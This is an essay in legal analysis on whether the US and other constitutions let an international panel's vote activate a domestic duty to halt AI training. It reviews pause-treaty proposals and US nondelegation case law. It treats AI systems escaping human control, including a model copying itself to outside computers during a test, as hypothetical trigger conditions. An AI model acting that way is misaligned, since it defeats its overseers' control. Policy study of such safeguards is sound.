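# Constitutional limits on letting an international body activate domestic legal duties

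## How a decision taken abroad becomes a duty at home

A treaty is a written agreement between states, and generally only states have duties under it. A company has to obey a treaty promise only after the law of the country where it operates has turned that promise into a domestic rule. Constitutions determine who must agree to this step, usually a parliament, and how much of the rule the parliament must settle when it votes.

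Turning a treaty commitment into a domestic duty becomes harder when the treaty leaves something for an international body to decide later. Under several proposals for controlling artificial intelligence (AI), governments would agree in advance that developers must stop training AI systems once those systems come close to escaping human control, and a group of experts would decide, perhaps years later, when that point had been reached. Parliament would vote once, before anyone knew when the duty would start. Whether that vote is enough depends on each country's constitution.

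### Treaties, statutes and dormant obligations

Negotiators agree on a treaty's text, the government signs it, and the state then ratifies it by formally declaring to the other parties that it accepts the treaty as binding. Most constitutions give the legislature a say before ratification. In the United States, the president can ratify a treaty only after two thirds of the senators present have consented, and the House of Representatives has no vote. American governments also conclude other kinds of international agreement through other procedures. In Germany, the legislature passes a statute approving any treaty that touches on subjects of federal legislation.

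Ratifying a treaty binds a state to other states, but many countries also need an implementing statute to put duties on people and companies. This domestic law turns the treaty promise into rules, with penalties and an agency in charge. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives two American examples. After the United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress passed an implementation act in 1998 and the Department of Commerce wrote regulations for American firms. After the country ratified the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, Congress amended the Clean Air Act to ban those chemicals.

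Some treaties need no such statute. American lawyers call a treaty self-executing when courts can enforce it directly. Whether a treaty qualifies depends largely on its wording. A rule that a judge could apply as it stands suggests that the treaty is self-executing, while a promise that governments will legislate suggests that it is not. The distinction matters politically because a self-executing treaty becomes domestic law without a vote in the House.

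A legislature can also enact a duty that binds no one until a stated event occurs. This is called a dormant obligation. For example, a statute might require riverside factories to close once a gauge shows the water above a certain height. The gauge is clearly not a lawmaker. The AI proposals replace the gauge with an international panel, called a trigger body, whose finding or vote activates the obligation.

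### From the finding to the court

Between the panel's finding and a halted computer lie five steps.

1. The trigger body makes its finding. It might vote, or its director might sign a report, depending on the procedure in the treaty. An expert opinion has no legal force of its own. It matters only because a treaty or statute attaches a consequence to it.
2. The state comes under a duty in international law. It must now see to it that the dangerous training stops on its territory, and it owes this to the other parties, who can protest, impose sanctions or start whatever dispute procedure the treaty offers.
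3. The company comes under a duty in domestic law. This requires either a self-executing treaty or an implementing statute, and in the case of an automatic halt the statute would contain a dormant obligation that the finding has just woken.
4. A national agency issues an enforcement order. It works out who is training above the limit, tells them to stop, and threatens fines or seizure if they carry on.
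5. A court decides. The company asks a judge to cancel the order, or the agency asks a judge to enforce it, and either way the judge has to ask which law obliged the company to stop.

A treaty can bind a state without binding the developer. Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a state cannot use its domestic law to excuse breaking a treaty. Article 46 allows a narrow exception where a state consented to a treaty in manifest breach of a fundamental domestic rule on who may conclude treaties. Outside that exception, a country whose implementing statute is missing or void would be in breach towards its treaty partners, while the developer could lawfully continue training at home.

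The constitutional question arises when a company comes under a new legal duty. Foreign experts can give opinions without constitutional authority, a government can make broad commitments to other governments if the legislature has consented in the proper form, and agencies and judges apply existing law. But a rule that forbids a firm to do something it could previously do is legislation, which constitutions reserve to the legislature and those it may validly authorise. The dispute in the United States is about the limits on delegating lawmaking power, while in Germany it is about how precisely parliament must know what it is consenting to.

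A statute may name the duty, the companies and the penalty, and leave only the starting date to depend on an international panel's finding. Its defenders can argue that parliament has made the whole law and that the panel merely reports a fact, like someone reading a gauge. A developer's lawyers can answer that the decision to stop an industry at a given moment is the most important part of the law, and that parliament never made that decision. The answer depends largely on how much judgment the finding involves, since reading a gauge involves none.

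Arms control has often avoided this problem. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, points out that governments own and operate nuclear weapons, whereas private companies do most AI development. A government can scrap its missiles by instructing its own officials, but it needs legal power over a company to stop its training run. An AI treaty therefore depends on domestic law from the start.

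### The proposals for a pause

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in late 2024. It builds on what Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other researchers had called "if-then commitments", promises that take effect only when tests find a specified dangerous capability. The parties, which would have to include the United States and China, would promise to halt potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to loss of control. AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models in Britain, the United States and elsewhere, would decide when that had happened. A developer could still go ahead with a general-purpose system by showing a regulator that the yearly risk of losing control was below a figure such as 0.002%. The governments would make this promise to one another, and the proposal leaves each to find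 its own legal means of stopping a company.

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), two of whom work at the Observatory, develop the idea further in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. They propose regulating every model trained with more than a threshold amount of compute, the calculation used in training. The institutes would set and revise this threshold and test models at intervals during development. If the institutes determined that a model posed an unacceptable risk, through loss of control, other malfunction or malicious use, the states "should ensure its development is paused".

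The same paper's abstract instead gives an international network of institutes "authority to pause development". If the institutes make a finding and states do the pausing, national law can place a domestic official between the institutes and the company, whereas a pause ordered by the institutes themselves needs direct legal force inside each country. The detailed recommendations favour the first design, since they give states ultimate responsibility for enforcement, including pauses. Scholefield and colleagues do not explain how a state would acquire the power to enforce a pause against a company, or how several institutes would reach a common decision. Membership is also unsettled. They note that China has no official national institute, although five Chinese organisations together perform similar functions.

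Scholefield and colleagues report that the British institute has acknowledged that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. They also cite the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A finding of unacceptable risk would therefore rest on experts weighing uncertain evidence, and a court could hardly treat it as a simple fact, like the reading on a gauge.

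Scher and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), have drafted the fullest treaty text. It aims to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, until developers can build it safely. From the start, Article IV would ban any training run above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), a measure of computing work. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Under paragraph 2(e), an international agency called the Coalition Technical Body could later order a pause of one training run, or of a whole class of runs, if monitoring revealed "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". The pause would last until the agency considered the runs safe to resume.

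Paragraph 2(e) does not specify whether the agency would address this order to the state where the run takes place or directly to the company. Paragraph 2(g) is clearer on a related case, requiring a state that discovers a run above the thresholds to halt it itself. Anyone turning the draft into law would have to settle who receives the order under 2(e), because an order to a state leaves it to national law to create the company's duty, while an order to a company presupposes that national law already gives the agency's orders direct effect.

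Under Article III, an Executive Council that initially consists of the United States and China supervises the agency, and each council member can veto its decisions. Those two countries would therefore cede less control than it first appears, since no pause could last against the will of either government. The veto does less for the legislature, because the government would cast it without Congress. Germany and Japan, which are not on the initial council, would have no veto. Article III also lets the agency's director change the compute thresholds immediately where delay would create a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it.

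The draft mentions domestic law mainly in its provisions on research. Article IX would have each state create or empower a national agency and pass whatever statutes it needs to punish banned research. Article IV has no matching clause for a pause order. Each state agrees only to ban the largest training runs and not to permit them within its jurisdiction. This reads as a promise to legislate, so it would be hard to call the article self-executing. Scher and colleagues mention the chemical weapons and ozone statutes in their notes on consolidating AI chips, along with the American constitutional rule on compensation for seized property. Their notes on Article IV do not address who may activate a duty.

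*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version of the treaty for general readers on the website If Anyone Builds It, gives the same power to pause to a body called the ISIA and also does not name the recipient of the order. It describes its drafters as "not well-versed in international law" and offers the text as an illustration, so it would be unfair to read the gaps as legal positions.

### The model halt

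None of these texts is complete enough to test against a constitution. A court would want to know who votes, on what question, and what a company must then do, and by when. The model halt is a hypothetical clause that supplies those details:

- The legislature approves a treaty and its implementing statute in advance.
- A panel of national AI safety institutes later votes that AI development has crossed a defined loss-of-control threshold.
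- Every developer training a model above a set compute limit must then stop within 72 hours.

These terms are assumed. The role of the institutes and the compute limit follow Scholefield and colleagues, while the panel vote and the 72-hour deadline are additions. The deadline leaves a parliament little time to debate and pass a new law, so the halt would depend on the approval given beforehand. The terms include no national veto, so a state whose institute voted against the finding would still have to stop its developers.

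The compute limit determines whom the halt would reach. Scholefield and colleagues list suggested treaty thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. The MIRI draft sets the limit at 10^24, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had already used more compute than that by mid-2025.

There is also a practical case for letting experts change the compute limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to a third each year, and some researchers want a review every couple of months. No parliament amends statutes that often. The EU's AI Act already lets officials adjust its threshold. A US executive order, since revoked, did the same, and a Californian bill that the governor vetoed would have. In each case, though, the power went to an authority of the same legal order. An international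 panel that could both start the halt and lower the limit would have considerably more power, because it would decide who owes the duty as well as when it begins. The model halt delegates only the decision on when the duty begins, and the legislature approves the limit itself.

### Where AI treaties stand

As of late November 2026, no treaty or statute with a trigger of this kind appears to be in force. Scholefield and colleagues describe the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI (2024) as the first legally binding international treaty on the subject, but it creates no body with power to stop a training run. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), a UN conference in Geneva ended on 21 November with countries agreeing to spend two more years on a possible accord about autonomous weapons, without committing to binding rules.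 The newspaper called the outcome the latest failure to set guardrails for AI. The talks concerned weapons rather than training, but they give some idea of the pace of international agreement on AI.

Support for something stronger consists mostly of appeals. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), a summary of a commentary by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, reports that more than 30 political leaders have endorsed a call for greater coordination and an international AI agency. Scher and colleagues conceded in 2025 that the political will for their proposed agreement did not yet exist.

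The nearest thing in American domestic law is a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry, as Barrett (2026) reported on 23 September in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. Congress itself would impose the ban, without waiting for a foreign panel's vote.

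## What Congress may leave to others to decide

Congress could also enact a halt in advance and let someone else decide when it starts. Article I vests all federal legislative power in Congress, and the Supreme Court reads this as barring Congress from delegating that power. Congress may still let others apply its laws and make choices in doing so. The rule that marks the boundary is called the nondelegation doctrine. Judges have developed several tests for it over two centuries, and the model halt would have to satisfy all of them.

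### Laws that wait for an event

A statute is contingent legislation if it creates a dormant obligation and leaves someone else to determine whether the event that activates it has occurred. The Supreme Court first approved such a law in *The Brig Aurora* (1813). In 1809 Congress had banned imports from Britain and France, which were interfering with American shipping during their war. The ban lapsed in 1810. Congress then provided that if either country stopped violating American neutral rights, the president would declare that fact by proclamation, and the ban would revive against the other country unless it changed its policy within three months. In November 1810 President James Madison proclaimed that France had complied. The ban on British goods revived the following February, and officials seized a cargo that the Aurora had carried from Britain to New Orleans.

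The owner's lawyer argued that Congress had given a presidential proclamation the force of law. The government's lawyer replied that Congress had only settled what evidence would prove the event. Justice William Johnson, writing for the Court, saw no reason why Congress could not revive a law conditionally as well as outright. The arrangement closely resembles the model halt because Congress wrote the duty, named the trade it would stop and left a later event to activate it. That event was far less clear-cut than a reading on a gauge. President Madison relied on a letter from Napoleon's foreign minister, and French seizures of American ships continued. Johnson did not consider in his short opinion whether Madison was right.

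In *Field v. Clark* (1892) the Court let Congress make duties depend on a vaguer event. The Tariff Act of 1890 let sugar, coffee, tea and a few other goods into the country free of duty. If the president found that a country exporting them taxed American goods at rates he deemed "reciprocally unequal and unreasonable", he had to suspend the exemption for that country, and duties that Congress had already fixed would apply. Justice John Marshall Harlan held that the president made no law, because Congress had set the rates and required him to act once he made the finding. The president was only Congress's agent in ascertaining the event, though Harlan conceded that he chose how long the suspension lasted. Justice Lucius Lamar and Chief Justice Melville Fuller disagreed, and thought that the clause did give him legislative power.

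Harlan's distinction depends on what the finder may consider. Someone who reports whether a condition chosen by Congress has occurred is finding a fact, even if the evidence is difficult. Someone who may also consider whether the consequence is desirable is deciding what the law should be. A safety panel that voted on whether a model met a written definition would be finding a fact. If its members could vote no because a halt would cost too much, or yes because they wanted to slow the industry down, they would be making policy. In both court cases, Congress assigned the finding to the president, and the Court had no reason to consider a finder outside the American government.

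### How much guidance Congress must give

Few modern statutes depend on a single event. More often, Congress gives an official a goal and lets him choose the means. Since *J.W. Hampton, Jr., & Co. v. United States* (1928), the Court has asked whether such grants contain an intelligible principle that the official must follow. The 1922 statute in that case let the president adjust a customs duty by up to half so that it offset the difference between production costs at home and in the main competing country. Chief Justice William Howard Taft found this instruction clear enough.

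Taft wrote of the "person or body" whom Congress authorises to act, a phrase that need not mean a federal official. Justice Elena Kagan read Taft's opinion more narrowly in the U.S. Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). She described Congress as seeking help from its "coordinate branches", the president and the courts, which do not include foreign panels.

The Court has struck down grants of power for lack of guidance in only two cases, both in 1935. *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan* is the more relevant to the model halt. Congress had authorised the president to ban interstate shipments of oil produced above state quotas. It had defined the forbidden shipments and set the penalties, which included up to six months in prison, and left open only whether and when the ban would apply. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes held the provision void because Congress had stated no policy,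 set no standard and required no finding to guide that choice. Justice Benjamin Cardozo, the only dissenter, found enough guidance in the statute's general aims. A statute that fully defines a duty can therefore still be struck down if it gives no guidance on when the duty takes effect.

The statute in *A.L.A. Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States* let trade groups draft "codes of fair competition" that bound a whole industry once the president approved them. One such code regulated wages, hours and sales in the New York poultry trade. The justices unanimously found that the statute's broad aims limited neither the drafters nor the president.

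Some justices have more recently supported a stricter rule. *Gundy v. United States* (2019) concerned a statute that left the attorney general to decide how far a new registration duty applied to people convicted of sex offenses before Congress passed it. Justice Elena Kagan and three colleagues upheld the statute by reading it as an order to register all of them as soon as feasible. Justice Samuel Alito supplied the fifth vote but said he would join a majority willing to reconsider the intelligible principle test. Justice Neil Gorsuch dissented, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Clarence Thomas.

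Gorsuch would let Congress ask others to fill in details, or to find the facts on which a rule depends, as long as Congress makes the policy judgments. He accepted *The Brig Aurora* as an example of proper fact-finding. A halt that depended on a well-defined fact could survive even his test, although he had findings by the executive branch in mind. A halt would fail the test if a panel were free to decide what risk was acceptable.

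### Power in private hands

Judges apply a separate and stricter rule, the private nondelegation doctrine, when power goes to bodies outside the government. *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936) concerned a statute that let the larger coal producers and a majority of miners set working hours and minimum wages for everyone else in the industry. The Court called this "delegation in its most obnoxious form" because the producers' interests were often adverse to those of the competitors they would control.

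*Currin v. Wallace* (1939) is the most useful case for defending a trigger vote. Under a tobacco statute, the secretary of agriculture could require official inspection at an auction market only if two thirds of the growers voting there approved, so a private vote decided whether the duty would bind that market. Hughes upheld the scheme because Congress had written the regulation itself and had only attached a condition to its use. The growers could accept or refuse the rule but could not change it, whereas the coal producers had written theirs.

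A panel in the model halt would have the same limited choice, but the growers were voting on a service meant to protect them, while foreign institutes would be voting on whether American companies must stop work. Some of the institutes would belong to governments whose developers compete with those companies. A developer's lawyers could argue that this conflict of interest brings the case closer to *Carter Coal*.

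Congress rewrote the coal statute after *Carter Coal*, and in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940) the Court upheld the new version. Under it, boards of producers proposed minimum prices, which a government agency could approve, reject or change. The boards were subordinate to the agency, so the agency made the law.

Courts have considered the same idea more recently in litigation over Amtrak, the national passenger railway. In 2008 Congress told Amtrak and the Federal Railroad Administration to write performance standards together, with an arbitrator to break any deadlock. The standards affected the freight companies that own most of the track. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in 2013 that Congress had unconstitutionally given regulatory power to a private company. The Supreme Court rejected that reasoning in 2015 because Amtrak counted as part of the government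 for this purpose.

The D.C. Circuit then objected on a different ground, that Amtrak had a commercial interest in regulating its competitors. In 2018 it resolved the problem by striking the provision for an arbitrator, which left Amtrak unable to set a standard unless the federal agency agreed. A self-interested body may apparently help write rules as long as an American official can reject them, a power no official would have under the model halt.

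### *Consumers' Research*

The Court applied both rules in *Consumers' Research*, decided six to three in June 2025. Since 1996 Congress has required telecommunications carriers to pay into a fund that subsidises service for poor and rural customers, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Each quarter the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the industry, sets the share of revenue that carriers must pay by dividing the fund's expected costs by the carriers' expected revenue. A private non-profit company, owned by an association of carriers, prepares the estimates.

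For the first quarter of 2022 the share was 25.2 percent. A campaign group called Consumers' Research, a carrier and several customers challenged it. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for them. It held that Congress's grant of power to the FCC, combined with the FCC's reliance on the company, violated the Constitution, but it did not decide whether either would do so alone.

Kagan, for the majority, first upheld the grant to the FCC. The statute requires the agency to collect "sufficient" money, which she read as both a minimum and a maximum. It also limits the subsidies to services that are affordable, essential to education, health or safety, and already used by a substantial majority of households. Kagan rejected the challengers' argument that a law raising revenue needs a numerical cap, because criteria in words can confine an official tightly and a law with a number in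 it can still leave him with boundless power. She also repeated that Congress must give more guidance for an action affecting the whole national economy than for a narrow technical question. A court would probably require substantial guidance for a halt to the largest AI training runs.

Her other holding concerned the private company. The FCC appoints its board, approves its budget and forbids it to make policy. To estimate revenue, the company only adds up figures that carriers send in. Estimating costs takes more skill, but FCC rules already fix who is eligible and how large the subsidies are. The FCC reviews the estimates, revises them if necessary, and publishes the resulting share. It then has 14 days to change the figure before it is "deemed approved".

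The challengers said that in practice the FCC approved whatever the company sent. Kagan held that the rate of approval did not matter, because the company's advice "cannot go into effect without an agency's say-so, regardless of how freely given". She also held that the two arrangements were lawful in combination, since each was lawful on its own.

The model halt requires no such decision by an American official, because the panel's vote itself starts the 72 hours. A drafter might try to add one by letting the vote take effect unless an American official objected before the deadline. The opinion gives limited support to this approach. The FCC's silence during the 14 days was harmless because the agency had already reviewed the figures and set the share itself. An official who stayed silent after a foreign vote would not have made any earlier decision.

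Kagan described the private delegation rule as one against letting "non-governmental entities" govern. The institutes on the panel are governmental, but most belong to other governments, and the case did not require her to say whether the rule covers them. A developer could argue that the reasons for the rule apply to them at least as strongly. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, who joined the majority, doubts that the rule exists, because she finds no support in the Constitution's text for a flat ban on private delegations.

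Justice Brett Kavanaugh also joined the majority but wrote separately about independent agencies, whose heads the president cannot dismiss at will. He objected that voters cannot hold any elected official responsible for such an agency's decisions, and suggested that courts might apply a stricter test to its powers or that Congress might have to approve its rules. The objection would be stronger against a panel with foreign members whom the president does not appoint and cannot remove.

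Gorsuch dissented, joined by Thomas and Alito. He considered the payments a tax and found no case in which the Court had let an agency impose a domestic tax without Congress setting the rate. He pointed out that, with no change in the statute, the share had risen from under 4 percent in 1998 to nearly 37 percent and annual spending had grown from $2.29 billion to $8.59 billion.

The two sides also read the same criteria differently. Congress had told the FCC to "consider" whether a service was essential and widely used. Kagan treated these as conditions that a service must meet. Gorsuch thought the FCC could weigh them against one another, so he read the statute as placing almost no limit on the agency. A drafter of the model halt can avoid that argument by listing conditions that must all be present before the panel may vote yes. Gorsuch did not rule on the private company's role, but he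 noted two further questions that no party had pressed: whether its board members' financial interests denied the carriers due process, and whether its leaders were officers who needed a constitutional appointment. Lawyers could raise both questions about a panel of foreign institutes.

### Plain words for large powers

Even when Congress may grant a power, a particular statute may not have granted it. Under the major questions doctrine, officials who claim power over a matter of great economic or political importance must show that Congress clearly gave them that power. The Court relied on this rule when it refused to read a power to "waive or modify" student-loan provisions as authority to cancel $430 billion of debt. The doctrine concerns how judges read statutes, so it limits officials who stretch old laws more than it limits Congress.

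The U.S. Supreme Court's justices divided over this question in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets the president "regulate" imports during a declared emergency. President Donald Trump used it to impose tariffs on goods from nearly every country. On 20 February 2026 the Court held, six to three, that the act does not authorize the president to impose tariffs.

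Roberts relied on the major questions doctrine, but only Gorsuch and Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined that part of his opinion. He observed that Congress usually limits the tariffs it lets presidents impose, and that one statute caps them at 15 percent for 150 days. He added that no president had used IEEPA for tariffs in half a century, and he refused to make an exception for emergencies. Kagan, Jackson and Justice Sonia Sotomayor reached the same result through an ordinary reading of the text and thought the doctrine unnecessary. Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito dissented.

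Gorsuch defended the doctrine as an old principle, citing a 1786 English case about the Company of Cutlers, which regulated knife-makers. Its officers had seized some badly made forks under a by-law. The judges ruled against the company because Parliament had never expressly given it a power as unusual as forfeiture.

Commentators disagree about how much of the major questions doctrine is left. The Congressional Research Service (2026) counted six opinions besides Roberts's, and a contributor to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) found that four opinions embrace the doctrine, each in its own way. The doctrine now "appears more tenuous", according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026), and Del Terzo (2026), in *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*, calls its future far from settled. Congress can avoid the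 dispute in a new statute by stating plainly that a trigger vote obliges named classes of developer to stop training, and by setting out the penalties.

The dispute matters more if Congress never passes such a statute. A president who had promised other governments a halt might then look for authority in IEEPA, which includes the power to prohibit transactions. But IEEPA covers only property in which a foreign country or its nationals have an interest, so it would not obviously reach an American company training a model in its own data centre. At least three justices would also ask for clear evidence that Congress meant the act to be used to shut down an industry.

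### Whether foreign affairs loosen the rules

A government defending the model halt would argue that the rules on delegation are weaker in foreign affairs. The main authority is *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.* (1936). Congress had let the president ban arms sales to Bolivia and Paraguay, then at war, if he found that a ban might help to restore peace. The Court upheld the resolution, and Justice George Sutherland reasoned that Congress could give the president freedom in external affairs that might be invalid in domestic ones. Kavanaugh likewise wrote in *Consumers' Research* that the nondelegation doctrine plays a more limited role in national security and foreign policy, and that the Court had never applied the major questions doctrine in those areas.

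Thomas goes furthest, in his dissent in the tariff case. He argues that the only power the Constitution forbids Congress to give away is its core legislative power, which he describes as the power to make rules binding people or property within the nation. Thomas says importing goods was a privilege when the founders wrote the Constitution, so Congress may let the president set the terms. He cites a long series of early statutes, including a 1794 act that let the president stop every ship in American ports whenever he thought public safety required it.

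Gorsuch objected that this view would let Congress hand most of its powers to the president without limit. Roberts, again for three justices, answered the government's narrower argument that courts should relax the demand for clear words in foreign affairs. He wrote that this made little sense for tariffs, since the Constitution gives Congress alone the power to impose them in peacetime. He left open whether it might make sense for other powers that touch on foreign affairs.

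None of these arguments helps the model halt much. Curtiss-Wright and Kavanaugh's concurrence both rest on the president's own constitutional role in foreign affairs, and under the model halt the president decides nothing. Thomas's theory counts against the clause. An order to stop using one's own computers on American soil binds persons and property within the nation, and he would not let Congress delegate the power to make such rules. The government could reply that AI escaping human control would threaten other countries too, and that a treaty makes the halt an external matter. That reply would be stronger if the president had to confirm the panel's finding, because Congress would then be delegating to him.

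### The challenge to the refrigerant statute

A recent case shows how these rules apply to a statute that carries out a treaty. The American Innovation and Manufacturing Act of 2020, or AIM Act, phases down hydrofluorocarbons, a class of refrigerants that contribute to global warming. It implements the 2016 Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol. The act sets a baseline from past production and consumption, then reduces the national total in steps, to 60 percent of the baseline from 2024, 30 percent from 2029 and 15 percent by 2036. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) divides each year's total among companies as tradable allowances, which they need to produce or import the chemicals.

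Choice Refrigerants wanted more allowances than it received. It argued that Congress had given the EPA legislative power by leaving it to run the allocation system. A unanimous D.C. Circuit panel found an intelligible principle because Congress had modelled the system on the one it created in 1990 for chemicals that deplete the ozone layer, so the EPA had an existing practice to follow.

Choice Refrigerants then asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. Dawson, Meyers and Lorenzen, representing two trade associations on the government's side, urged the justices to refuse in their May 2026 *Brief in Opposition*. They argue that the case is a commercial dispute framed as a constitutional one, and that the act's links to a treaty and to world trade make it a poor occasion for rethinking the nondelegation doctrine. The Court's docket, No. 25-1079, records the outcome of the petition, which anyone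 planning to rely on the D.C. Circuit's ruling will need to know.

The ruling supports part of the model halt. Congress set the quantities and dates for refrigerants itself, much as it would set the compute limit, the 72 hours and the penalties. But the phasedown follows a calendar, and no company's duty depends on a vote abroad. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a case about another chemical under the Montreal Protocol, the same court was much warier of later decisions by the treaty's parties.

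### Fact and policy in the model halt

A court would probably break the clause into separate decisions and ask who makes each of them.

| Decision | Who makes it | Fact or policy |
|---|---|---|
| Which training runs the halt covers | Congress, through the compute limit | Policy, already settled |
| How much compute a run has used | The enforcing agency | Fact |
| What counts as loss of control | Congress, if its definition is precise; otherwise the panel | Policy |
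| Whether AI has crossed the threshold | The panel | Fact or policy, depending on the definition |
| How soon developers must stop, and the penalty | Congress | Policy, already settled |
| When training may resume | Nobody named | Policy, not settled |

Most of the constitutional risk lies in how Congress defines the threshold. Congress could provide, for example, that a model crosses it by copying itself to a computer outside its developer's control during a specified test. Experts might disagree about the evidence, but the question would be one of fact. If Congress instead asked whether a model posed an "unacceptable risk", the wording in the treaty proposal by Scholefield and colleagues, the panel would have to decide how much danger society should tolerate. *Field v. Clark* offers some support for such language, since the president there judged whether foreign duties were "unreasonable".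 But in that case an elected American official made the finding, and the consequence was a duty on imported sugar and similar goods.

A numerical limit in the definition would confine the panel only if Congress also fixed the method for estimating the risk. Kagan's point about numerical caps applies here as well. Congress could adopt the Existential Risk Observatory's suggested yearly limit of 0.002 percent as its own policy, but nobody can measure the risk of losing control directly, and any estimate depends on which scenarios the experts include and how they weigh them.

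The choice of tests raises the same difficulty. If the statute fixed the tests, the panel would have less room to make policy, but the tests would become outdated as the technology changed. Congress could let the panel revise them within stated limits, as it let the FCC update the list of subsidised services, though the FCC, unlike the panel, is an American agency.

The model halt also has no rule for when it ends. Harlan accepted that the president could choose how long to suspend the sugar exemption because Congress had told him to suspend it for as long as he judged just. If the treaty let the panel lift the halt whenever it thought fit, the panel would control how long an American industry stayed closed, and a court would look for guidance from Congress on that decision too. Congress could require the panel to lift the halt once the stated conditions ended, or set a date on which the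 halt lapsed unless Congress renewed it.

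## International bodies in US courts and statutes

The Supreme Court has never decided whether an international body's vote can impose a duty on an American company. A federal appeals court addressed a closely related question in 2006, and Congress has passed several statutes that give weight to decisions made abroad. The best evidence available on how the model halt would fare is how those statutes work and how presidents and critics have reacted to them.

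### The methyl bromide case

Farmers inject methyl bromide into soil to kill pests before planting crops such as strawberries and tomatoes. The gas also damages the ozone layer, and in 1997 the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed that developed countries would stop producing and importing it by 2005. Some growers had no good substitute, so the Protocol made an exception for whatever amounts the parties later "decide to permit" for "critical uses".

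The United States asked for about 10,000 metric tons for 2005. Expert committees reviewed the request, and the parties deadlocked in November 2003 before agreeing on 8,942 tons at a special meeting in March 2004. Up to 7,659 tons could come from new production or imports, and the rest had to come from existing stocks. The parties also agreed that each country should take its stocks into account and apply earlier criteria that required users to take every feasible step to reduce their need.

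The EPA's December 2004 rule allowed the full 7,659 tons without subtracting the rest of the American stockpile, which was apparently at least as large as the whole allowance. It also let non-critical users draw on that stockpile. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued. It pointed out that the Clean Air Act lets the EPA exempt critical uses only "to the extent consistent with the Montreal Protocol". NRDC argued that the agency had to obey the parties' decisions because the Protocol let them define the exemption.

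Judge Raymond Randolph rejected this argument in the D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006). He held that the parties' decisions were not "law" within the meaning of the Clean Air Act and that federal courts could not enforce them. He found nothing in the Protocol to suggest that later decisions about the exemption would bind domestic courts. He also found that the decisions did not clarify an ambiguous term, because the Protocol had no detailed conditions to clarify, only an "agreement to agree".

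Randolph also relied on the parties' later conduct. When they met to approve exemptions for 2006, they did not criticise the American rule or start the Protocol's non-compliance procedure. He compared the case to a hypothetical treaty with Germany and France to conserve fossil fuel. If delegates later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, he reasoned, nobody would think that American traffic law had changed.

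### What the court left undecided

Randolph reasoned that if NRDC were right, Congress would either have handed lawmaking power to an international body or have let others amend a treaty without the president's signature and the Senate's consent. He thought either possibility raised serious constitutional questions, so he preferred a different reading of the statute, as judges often do when one of two plausible readings might be unconstitutional. He wrote that the court "need not confront" the constitutional issue, so the court did not hold that Congress may never delegate to an international body.

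Senior Judge Harry Edwards agreed with the result but wanted a narrower ruling that did not rely on Randolph's constitutional concerns. In his view, only two points controlled the case: the Protocol did not suggest that the decisions would bind domestic courts, and the decisions did not interpret any ambiguous treaty language. He also stressed that the case did not settle whether American courts must follow an international tribunal when the United States has promised in a treaty to accept its judgments.

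A developer challenging the model halt could quote Randolph's warning but not rely on his holding, which he limited to side agreements reached "without congressional action". The halt would rest on a statute that names the panel's vote and attaches a duty to it. Randolph could choose a milder reading because the Clean Air Act did not expressly mention the parties' decisions. The halt statute's plain wording would protect the halt from the major questions doctrine, but it would also rule out a milder reading, so judges would have to decide whether Congress may give a foreign panel this power.

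Duncan Hollis, who had been a lawyer on the American delegation at the 2003 and 2004 meetings, criticised the ruling in a post titled *NRDC v. EPA* on the international law blog Opinio Juris. Randolph had treated the decisions as political commitments, as if the only alternative were a rule enforceable in American courts. Hollis pointed to a third possibility, that a decision binds the United States towards other countries even though no American court can enforce it. He had never heard anyone at the meetings suggest that the decisions had no legal force.

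John Knox, replying to Hollis, agreed that this third possibility was the usual position for such decisions. But he thought the Clean Air Act might have ruled it out, because the Act required the EPA to stay consistent with the Protocol.

Cotter (2008), in *Unconstitutionally Limiting Congressional Treaty Power*, goes further and argues that the court should have ruled for NRDC. Congress had incorporated the Protocol into the Clean Air Act and had barred any reading of the act that undercut American obligations under the Protocol, which is a serious answer to Randolph's reading of the statute. But Cotter, then a law student, also relies on a Protocol clause that makes the parties' "adjustments" binding, and both sides had agreed that the critical-use decisions were not adjustments.

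### Adjustments and fixed dates

An adjustment changes the timetable for chemicals that the Protocol already covers. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which each country has to ratify. The Congressional Research Service's *Stratospheric Ozone Treaties and the Kigali Amendment* (2022) explains that an adjustment needs the support of two thirds of the parties, including separate majorities of the developing countries with special terms and of all other countries. The parties can therefore adopt an adjustment over American objections, and the Protocol makes it binding on all of them.

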